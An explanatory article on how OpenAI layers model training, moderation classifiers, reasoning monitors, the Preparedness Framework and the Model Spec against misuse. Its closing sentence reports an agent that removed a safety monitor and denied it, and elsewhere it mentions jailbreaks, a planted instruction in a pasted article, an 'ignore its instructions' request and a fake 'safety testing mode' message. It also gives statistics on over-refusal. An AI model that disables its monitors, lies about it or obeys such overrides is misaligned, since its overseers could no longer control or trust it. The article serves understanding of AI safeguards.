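# How OpenAI divides safety between trained model behavior and separate monitors

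## What a model is trained to do and what separate filters do

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, an assistant that runs on large language models. It also sells access to those models through an API, an interface that lets other companies build them into their own products. Most requests are harmless, but a few could help someone cause serious harm, and OpenAI has two broad ways of preventing that. It can train the model to behave safely, which is a model-level safeguard because the behavior is present wherever the model runs. It can also add system-level safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that scan conversations, monitors that block answers, and account bans. Both kinds apply OpenAI's safety policy, a detailed set of rules for each subject on which content the company disallows.

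Outside researchers divide the field in much the same way. In GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of developers' practices from August 2026, Isabella Duan and colleagues put data filtering and post-training at the level of the model, and monitoring and access control at the level of deployment. (GovAI is a nonprofit that studies AI governance.)

### How training shapes an answer

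A language model first learns from a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any text, harmful or not. In one common form of the next stage, post-training, the developer has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example. An update had made an earlier model too flattering, so OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. For GPT-5, OpenAI also scored responses for flattery and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI explained that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than post-training does. System cards are the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, and much of the public evidence about its safeguards comes from them.

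For years, safety training mainly taught models to help fully with requests that the safety policy allowed and to refuse all others. A model trained this way can over-refuse, which means refusing a request that the policy allows, such as a student's question about how a toxin affects nerves. It can also comply with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get help that the model was trained to withhold.

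Biology makes the line hard to draw because so many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same help serves legitimate and harmful ends. A vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about growing a virus, in identical words. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5 card that a model can often answer such a question safely at a high level, while a detailed and actionable answer could help an attacker. All-or-nothing refusal suits such questions poorly. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes OpenAI's default for the general public as high-level insight that an expert can use, without the detail that a novice would need.

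More cautious models tend to be somewhat less helpful. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 0.970 for safe responses to dual-use biology prompts, up from 0.911 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On benign prompts, the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

### One biology question, from account to review

Suppose a ChatGPT user says an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing and asks what to change. The system described in the Astra card would handle the question roughly as follows.

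Before the model responds, the user's account already affects which restrictions apply. Most people have general access. A vetted life-sciences organization may have trusted access, which loosens some restrictions for approved users, and an account with a history of worrying requests may face stricter settings.

The model then reasons about the question before answering. OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models to consider the safety policy at this point. The model might explain in general terms why such experiments fail and leave out the specific fix, or it might refuse. If the user has included a successful jailbreak, the model might instead begin to write what the user wants.

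OpenAI runs separate classifiers alongside the model. A fast topical classifier checks only whether the conversation touches a sensitive field. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor compares the answer with the policy and can block it. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read the model's activations during generation and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

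OpenAI uses the monitor partly to catch the model's mistakes, but also to enforce a tighter limit than the one it trains into the model. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as one example of dual-use help that the monitor additionally restricts. The model may answer such a question as it was trained to, and the monitor may still block the answer.

A block may also have consequences for the account. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company can then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. In its 2025 biology post, OpenAI said it may also notify law enforcement in egregious cases.

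This last stage matters because OpenAI assumes in its threat model that a novice attacker would probe persistently and probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps. The company therefore worries less about one bad answer that slips past one layer. OpenAI writes that it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". It calls its assumption about novices a hypothesis, and the argument is weaker for any single answer that would remove a major obstacle by itself.

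### Why a developer might want both

Training has two advantages over separate filters. First, the trained behavior is part of the model, so it still works when someone downloads the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs the model on a private computer, although that person can also try to train the safe behavior away. Second, a trained model can write the useful part of an answer and omit the rest, whereas a filter mostly lets text through or blocks it.

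Filters are easier to manage than trained behavior. A developer can update a classifier when a new jailbreak appears without retraining the main model, and can use different settings for a vetted laboratory and an anonymous account. The developer can also test a filter alone by running it on labeled conversations and counting its errors. Trained behavior can be adjustable too, since OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations.

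Recall is the share of unsafe items that a safeguard catches, so a safeguard with low recall lets dangerous material through. A false positive is a harmless item that the safeguard flags. When misuse is rare, even a good filter produces many false positives. In a hypothetical set of one million biology conversations, 100 are unsafe. A monitor with 95% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations would catch 95 unsafe ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, which is a good reason to investigate further before banning anyone.

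A filter's main weakness is that it may not be running. OpenAI can switch it off for some customers, or a product may not support it. For example, OpenAI built a related monitor that looks for unauthorized actions by the model itself, but does not apply it to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for developers. OpenAI's monitors also don't cover models that people run from downloaded weights.

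Using both kinds of safeguard helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 5% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail on 0.25% of dangerous requests, or one in 400. If every prompt that defeats the model also defeats the monitor, both fail on one in 20, which is no better than having no monitor. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology behavior separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. That should help with shared technical weaknesses but not with a gap in the safety policy, because the model and the monitor would both have that gap.

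### The Preparedness Framework

For the gravest risks, OpenAI has a written policy on when it needs such safeguards and who decides whether they are good enough. It first published the policy in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

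Each field has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when it opens a qualitatively new route. In biology, High means the model can give "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This help is judged against the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then would not qualify. Critical means the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

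These ratings describe what a model can do. To keep safeguards from affecting the results, OpenAI's evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The ratings still involve judgment. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its biology assessments rest on assumptions about weapons development that are hard to test. A few weeks later, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

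OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology to outside users. At the Critical level, the requirement starts during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The text does not say what those safeguards would be, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also notes this gap. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, in 2026, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient. In biology, OpenAI was still preparing for a model that might reach Critical.

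The decision to release starts with a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

Against malicious users, a case for release can draw on three claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

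- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. OpenAI suggests testing this with red-teamers, people who attack the safeguards on purpose, and measuring what they achieve for a given amount of resources.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, monitors and reviewers stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The evidence here includes recall, precision (the share of flags that are correct), and the time that staff take to act or to close off a known jailbreak.
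- Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use the model for severe harm. OpenAI can widen access in stages and watch for abuse.

The first claim rests mainly on model-level safeguards, and the other two rest mainly on system-level ones. The framework does not rank the claims. It requires that "one or more" of them address each plausible route to harm, so OpenAI can release a model with weak refusals if its monitoring is strong enough, or vice versa.

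### Four tests of primary responsibility

The framework leaves that choice open, so one has to look at each release to see whether safety depends mainly on the trained model or on separate filters. "Primary responsibility" can mean at least four things, and each suggests a different test.

The order test identifies which safeguard acts first. In the virus example, once the account settings are in place, this is usually the model, since the monitor can only check an answer once the model has written it. The test is easy to apply but shows little about how important that safeguard is, because an early safeguard may stop only careless people.

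In the Astra card, OpenAI calls model training "one layer of defense" and describes the misuse monitor as an extra layer beyond the model's refusals. Under the wording test, which looks at what OpenAI says, this makes the monitor sound like a supplement. But such phrases sometimes concern a different danger. When OpenAI wrote that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment", it was discussing a model that takes unauthorized actions of its own accord, not a user looking for a pathogen protocol.

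The release test identifies which safeguard the case for release depends on. One way to apply it is to imagine the Safeguards Report without a particular safeguard and consider whether the Safety Advisory Group could still have recommended release. This test comes closest to what most people would mean by responsibility. It is also the hardest to apply from outside, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the report and outsiders often have to infer the answer.

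The failure test is to check what still protects people when one safeguard fails. If a jailbreak gets past the model's trained behavior, the monitor and the account review remain. If there is no monitor, only the trained behavior and any account controls remain, and downloaded weights have no account controls.

The order test and the failure test can lead to different conclusions about the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released with monitors around it, was normally the first safeguard to act on a request, so by the order test the model had primary responsibility. But OpenAI later reported that Sol resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology only 5.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for Astra. The failure test therefore places primary responsibility on the monitors and account reviews. If those jailbreaks resemble what real attackers try, the case for releasing Sol must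 also have depended on the monitors and reviews.

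## The moderation endpoint and its successors

The moderation endpoint, a free API service launched in 2022, is OpenAI's oldest separate filter still in service. It is much simpler than the monitors around GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer sends it text, and it returns a score for each of several kinds of harmful content. It cannot write text and does not block anything.

### The 2022 classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) described how OpenAI built the model behind the endpoint. OpenAI replaced the output layer of a small GPT model with eight scoring units, one per category. The five broad categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three were severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence.

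The model learned these categories from examples that people had labeled, so its quality depended on the labels. The team wrote detailed instructions and held regular sessions on cases where the outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. For each category, the auditors checked ten items that annotators had labeled as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. A random sample would have shown little because almost all text is harmless, so an annotator who marked everything as harmless would agree with an auditor nearly every time.

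Finding enough harmful examples was also difficult. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so someone reading prompts at random would find about one in every 6,000. The team used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of real traffic, and the team then selected some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people labeled these items, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

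Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection over three rounds, adding about 2,000 examples in each. About 40% of the examples chosen by active learning belonged to at least one undesired category, against 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. At those rates, a batch of 2,000 contains about 13 hateful threats with active learning and probably one or none with random selection.

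The team measured the finished classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and recall across all cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1. On OpenAI's test set, the classifier scored 0.80 for hate and 0.74 for violence, while Perspective API, a comment filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 0.69 and 0.52. On Jigsaw's dataset of toxic comments, Perspective did better in most categories. The team attributed this to differing definitions, since each filter did best on data labeled according to its own.

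OpenAI's researchers also reported the classifier's weaknesses. An early version rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Adding 69,000 artificial examples, many of which applied the same insult to both a group of people and a harmless object, raised the classifier's average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551 at that stage. But the bias remained, and the word "gay" could still make text rate as more hateful. The classifier also handled deliberate misspellings poorly, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

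### How OpenAI divided the work for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it used these classifiers both to train the model and to police users. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has separate sections on "model mitigations" and "system safety", which correspond closely to model-level and system-level safeguards.

On the model side, OpenAI collected prompts, mostly from real use, and sorted them into content categories with the help of the Moderation API, GPT-4 and human reviewers. During training, another copy of GPT-4 graded many of the model's answers against a written rubric, whose categories could include a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and, to discourage needless refusals, for answering safe ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was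 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

On the system side, classifiers and human reviewers looked for violations of the usage policies. OpenAI could warn, suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly sent violating prompts. It said moderation classifiers played a key role in this work and offered several of them to developers through the endpoint.

OpenAI wrote that model-level safety "reduces the burden on other safety-relevant infrastructure such as monitoring". By the wording test, the trained model is therefore the main safeguard, and the classifiers handle what remains. But OpenAI gave two reasons why training was not enough. First, jailbreaks still worked, so monitoring and usage policies were needed alongside it. Second, a trained refusal affects every use of the model, although the right answer can depend on the product. For example,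 "I will kill you" may be fine in a crime story but is unacceptable from a chatbot for children.

### The endpoint today

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the text-only classifier with a model built on GPT-4o, which can also process images. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two new text-only categories: instructions for wrongdoing, and instructions for wrongdoing that involves violence. OpenAI had also worked on performance across languages, and in an internal test of 40 languages, the new model improved on the old one in 98% of them and by 42% overall.

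That model is still current. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for developers, lists no later dated version, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results from the original release. On public test data, the AUPRC for harassment was 0.83, up from 0.62 in 2022, while the score for hate stayed at about 0.79. The comparison is rough because the new results include the two wrongdoing categories, which the 2022 labels did not cover.

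OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, describes thirteen categories and subcategories. All of them apply to text, and six also apply to images. For each one, the endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. It also returns one overall flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the cut-off for turning a score into a flag is internal to OpenAI. A developer who wants a known cut-off therefore has to set one using the scores.

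OpenAI's guide includes the result for a single frame from a war film. The endpoint gave it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and it flagged only the first. Suppose three developers receive this same result:

- A homework app for children blocks any image that scores above 0.2 for graphic violence. It blocks the frame, even though the endpoint did not flag that category.
- A photo-sharing site sends every flagged image to a human moderator, who recognizes the film and approves it.
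- A film archive ignores both violence categories and shows the frame.

The thresholds and products are invented, but they follow OpenAI's advice to treat scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer can also request scores along with an answer from one of OpenAI's models. The model still writes its answer as usual, so the developer has to check the scores before showing it. If the app displays the answer word by word as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, too late to stop the user from reading it. Even a good refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

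### Who is responsible on the API

In ChatGPT, OpenAI runs both the model and the product, so it decides how to act on a classifier's score. On the API, the developer decides how to act on scores for the moderation endpoint's categories. Developers don't have to use the endpoint. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it but says they may prefer to build their own filter.

OpenAI also runs its own safety classifiers on API traffic, separately from the moderation endpoint. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI can block an individual end user, or the developer's whole organization if it cannot tell which user sent the risky requests. Developers can help OpenAI tell users apart by attaching a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. OpenAI can also give developers feedback when it detects violations in their applications, and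 its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that the identifiers make this feedback more useful.

An API product can therefore have up to three safeguards: the model's training, any filter the developer adds, and OpenAI's own checks. If the developer adds no filter, a hateful or sexual answer that the model produces despite its training may reach the user unless one of OpenAI's checks covers it. Under the failure test, the training then matters much more than it would in ChatGPT.

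### Does it cover biological weapons?

None of the thirteen categories is about biology. The closest is "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illicit acts when the text also mentions violence or getting a weapon. An explicit request for help with a biological weapon would fit. The user who asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing mentions no crime, violence or weapon, so no category clearly covers the question, even if the answer could be dangerous.

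*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test, compared 24 filters and language models on eleven kinds of harmful requests. The endpoint caught 88.0% of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests. That is high for a filter without a CBRN category, but the test included only unambiguously harmful requests, so the result gives almost no information about how the endpoint handles dual-use questions.

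OpenAI built separate monitors for biology, such as the one for its o3 model in 2025, instead of relying on the moderation endpoint. It also handles some other grave harms separately. For example, it tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse images to the endpoint, and offers approved organizations a dedicated classifier for checking images.

### What outside tests found

The most detailed published test of the endpoint's errors concerns hate speech. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the others, but both made many mistakes.

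OpenAI's endpoint made different errors on different kinds of text. On a set of real posts in which the prejudice was often implied, it missed 53.4% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. On a set of short posts with explicit language, it missed 8.9% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services relied heavily on words for groups, such as "black". The services tended to miss coded insults and to flag posts by people who were arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur.

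Some of these errors come from the threshold for flagging a post, not from the scores. On the posts with implied prejudice, the endpoint's overall accuracy was 67.4%, but its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) was 81.1%. The scores contained more information than the flags. The researchers asked providers for better guidance on setting thresholds. Such guidance matters a good deal when OpenAI leaves the final decision to developers.

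Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows and found that OpenAI's moderation flagged a substantial portion of them. A developer who blocked every flagged text would have lost many harmless plot summaries.

OpenAI released its new moderation model about five weeks after Hartmann's team finished, so these error rates are for the old one. The new model may well do better, but OpenAI has published little that would show whether it does for the groups in the study. In its 2026 information sheet, OpenAI says the model may still be biased against some groups and describes the 2022 fix with artificial examples, but gives no error rates by group.

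### A filter that takes the policy as input

Any classifier of this kind has to infer the annotators' rules from labeled examples, because it never receives the rules themselves. If OpenAI changes a rule, it has to get new labels and retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released a different kind of filter, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It consists of two reasoning models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which OpenAI made by further training its downloadable gpt-oss models. A developer gives the model a written policy and the content to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. For instance, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and use it the same day. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for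 protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy figures from three tests. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit only if it judged the content correctly under all of them. The other two tests used the public data from the 2022 paper and ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot. Both were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number.

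| Model | Correct on all policies | 2022 data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are better than they look. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The extra training clearly helped on this test, where the smaller safeguard model beat the model it was trained from by more than eleven points and roughly matched the much larger GPT-5.

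The table includes no ordinary trained classifier, so it can't show whether reasoning about a policy works better than learning from examples. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and suggests training one for complex risks. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, however, the smaller safeguard model caught 97.4% of the CBRN requests, about nine percentage points more than the endpoint.

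Reasoning is also slower and more expensive. When Waibl and colleagues used the ordinary gpt-oss-120b as a filter, it took 0.72 seconds per request. The best specialized filter, Qwen3Guard, took 0.19 seconds and caught about as many harmful requests. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning the safeguard models return may include invented content that does not reflect the policy, so developers can't fully trust it.

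### The Safety Reasoner

OpenAI developed this approach for its own use before releasing it. Its internal version, the Safety Reasoner, is a reasoning monitor trained with rewards for reaching the same judgments as human experts. OpenAI says it can update the tool's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and uses a lot of computation to check outputs, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

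To limit the computing time this takes, OpenAI uses small models like those behind the endpoint to filter content by topic before it reaches the Safety Reasoner in biology and self-harm. OpenAI based the two-tier monitor for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on this approach. In biology, the older type of classifier now only flags content for closer review and no longer has to recognize a dangerous answer. A false positive at this stage mostly wastes computing time, whereas a miss means that the Safety Reasoner never checks the answer.

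When OpenAI rewrites a rule, the Safety Reasoner can apply the new version at once, but OpenAI has to retrain the main model to follow it. Until that retraining is done, the monitor may be the only safeguard that enforces the new rule.

The wording test is less conclusive here than it was for GPT-4. In the announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says that it trains its models to respond safely and adds "additional layers of protection", which makes safety classifiers sound secondary. But later in the same paragraph, it says these classifiers "have long been a primary layer of defense".

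## The Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and trains its models to follow it. A monitor such as the Safety Reasoner only has to judge whether content breaks a rule, but the main model also has to decide what to write instead and whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The Spec covers both of these decisions.

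*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. Staff, developers and policymakers can read and dispute what the company intends. The Spec describes the intended behavior but not the training that produces it. It also omits some internal policy distinctions, so a detailed rule in the biology safety policy, for example, may not appear there.

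### What the Spec leaves to other systems

The Spec describes the model, but a product such as ChatGPT also includes features like memory, along with monitoring and policy enforcement. "Safety is much more than model behavior, and we believe in defense in depth," OpenAI wrote in the March post. Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. OpenAI also has usage policies, which set rules for customers rather than the model.

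The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025 is specific about where the model's job ends. In each of these situations, OpenAI relies partly on something other than the model:

| Situation | What the model should do | What else OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A shop owner asks how people shoplift | List common methods without detailed instructions | Usage policies, and action against accounts that misuse the answer |
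| Someone wants text that could serve a scam | Usually help, unless the user reveals an illicit aim | Usage policies, which OpenAI enforces mainly at the system level |
| Someone supplies restricted text to translate | Translate it without adding or correcting dangerous details | Blocks on specific requests, and monitoring for unusual activity |
| A user seems to be planning a crime | Decline to help, but not report the user | Automated monitoring, human review and, for severe threats, possible referral to the police |

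OpenAI says that violations such as spam and scams are "primarily addressed at a system level" because the harm depends on what someone does with the text. The same email asking a customer to pay an overdue bill could be honest or fraudulent.

The model often has too little information to tell the difference. In the March post, OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation or which safeguards exist outside the model. The Spec also bars the model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and a dishonest user could lie anyway. A monitor with access to an account's earlier conversations has more information.

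In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to "red-line principles", one of which is that nobody should use its models to facilitate severe harms, including the creation of biological weapons. No model could keep this commitment by itself, because a user could split a weapons project into many innocent-looking questions, none of which the model should refuse. Keeping it therefore depends partly on a person or system reviewing activity across the whole account.

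### The chain of command

A model can receive instructions from OpenAI, from the developer of an app and from the person using it. The chain of command is the Spec's system for deciding which of them apply. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
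3. Developer: instructions from a company or person building on the API.
4. User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as not swearing, that the model can drop when the context suggests it. A request to talk like a realistic pirate would be enough.

Some of OpenAI's defaults have developer or user authority, which means people can override them, but only explicitly. Web pages, files and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. If a user pastes an article that contains a hidden instruction to forward private emails, the model should treat the instruction as information and not follow it.

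To apply the system, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with a higher level, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest according to their purpose as well as their wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor that gives hints but no full solutions. If a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student.

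In another example, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and a user then asks for a sexual story about a child. The model should still refuse, because root rules outrank system messages. OpenAI says that unrestricted models can be very useful for safety testing, but that the models it releases to the public should follow the root rules.

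The Spec also covers jailbreaks. Under the Spec, a lower-level message should not change how the model interprets a higher-level rule, even if the message claims that thousands of people will die, offers a clever interpretation of the Spec, or asks the model to play a character. OpenAI's training does not always produce this behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed weak resistance to biology jailbreaks.

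### Rules that no user or developer can override

OpenAI tries to keep the root rules few, and most of them are prohibitions. The rules about misuse are mainly in the section "Stay in bounds", which sorts some content into three categories. The only prohibited content is sexual material involving minors, which the model must never produce, even when translating a user's own text. Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, and the model may handle it only by transforming what a user has supplied. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is allowed in contexts like medicine, history or art. The limit on sensitive content has system authority, so OpenAI can adjust it.

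Other root rules bar the model from helping with illicit acts, encouraging self-harm, praising violent extremism, demeaning protected groups, and tailoring political messages to manipulate particular people. They also bar it from trying to preserve itself or avoid shutdown, and from appointing itself an enforcer of the law.

Because the rule on dangerous information is a root rule, a developer can't switch it off by telling the model that its users are vaccine researchers. To give a vetted laboratory more detail, OpenAI has to use its detailed policies and training or loosen the safeguards outside the model.

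### How the model should treat dangerous information

The Spec calls dangerous information an "information hazard" and says the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could hurt people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. That includes any step in creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the information is dual-use, the model should stick to neutral facts and leave out instructions, calculations and strategic insights that would increase the risk. For instance, it may describe methamphetamine and name its chemical components, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even in answer to a historical question.

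A separate root rule, on illicit behavior, depends on what the user has revealed about their purpose. OpenAI illustrates it with two questions about the same sphere. One user asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, and wants to know its volume to buy enough explosives. Another asks only for the volume of such a bomb.

The answer to both users is the same calculation, 4/3 × π × r³, which gives about 4.19 cubic meters for this radius. The model should refuse the first user, even though the formula is in school textbooks, because OpenAI considers helping an implicit endorsement of the plan. Declining to discuss bombs and then giving the volume of "a sphere" would also be a violation. The model should give the second user the answer and note that explosives are dangerous. Refusing the second user or asking whether they intend to build the bomb would be a violation.

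A user can therefore get a number by hiding a plan that, if admitted, would lead the model to refuse. This does little harm here, since anyone can work out the volume of a sphere. When the answer itself is dangerous, the rule on information hazards also applies, and hiding the plan should not help. For example, the model should not give a user the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, whatever the reason for asking.

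OpenAI's biology examples are easier to decide than the failing experiment with a respiratory virus. The model may confirm that the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a "select agent", a category for especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. It must refuse to explain how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger amount for a harmful purpose. The failing experiment falls between these. The user has revealed no bad intent, so the decision depends on how much detail is too much. The Spec sets no exact limit for this kind of troubleshooting, so OpenAI has to set one in its detailed safety policy.

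### How the Spec has changed

The rule against information hazards dates from the first version. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* divided the document into objectives, rules and default behaviors, and this rule was one of six. The others covered the chain of command, the law, creators' rights, privacy, and "not safe for work" content.

The February 2025 version gave more weight to helping. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described "Stay in bounds" as a complete account of the reasons a model should refuse, so the model should help if no rule in the Spec calls for a refusal. OpenAI also committed to intellectual freedom, under which no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. It placed the Spec in the public domain so that other developers could reuse it.

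In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the highest level of the chain of command from "Platform" to "Root" and put it above System, making clear that not even the company's own system messages could override Root rules. Until then, the two levels had the same authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In the same update, OpenAI adopted safe completion as the style for refusals. For example, when a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline but offer to help appeal the insurer's decision. OpenAI also added rules for agents, models that take actions such as sending emails or buying tickets.

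In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to the Model Spec on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model. In December it added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should interact with teenagers.

OpenAI made its largest reorganization of the Spec on October 29, 2026, arranging it around five values. It calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. The others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on using context such as past conversations,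 retired most of its rules on style, and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The red-line principles had not changed, and the chain of command was fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz did find that OpenAI had lowered the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level. OpenAI had also changed its description of the purpose of root rules to put less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and legal violations, though most of the key elements remained. It had added a section instructing GPT to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The reorganization therefore probably changed little in the written rules that apply to someone seeking a pathogen protocol.

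### Do the models meet the Spec?

OpenAI treats the Spec as a target. In the March 2026 post, OpenAI said the Spec usually describes behavior zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It gave several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec. No training process can cover every situation that arises among so many users. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

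The gap remained in October, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quoted OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin noted that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

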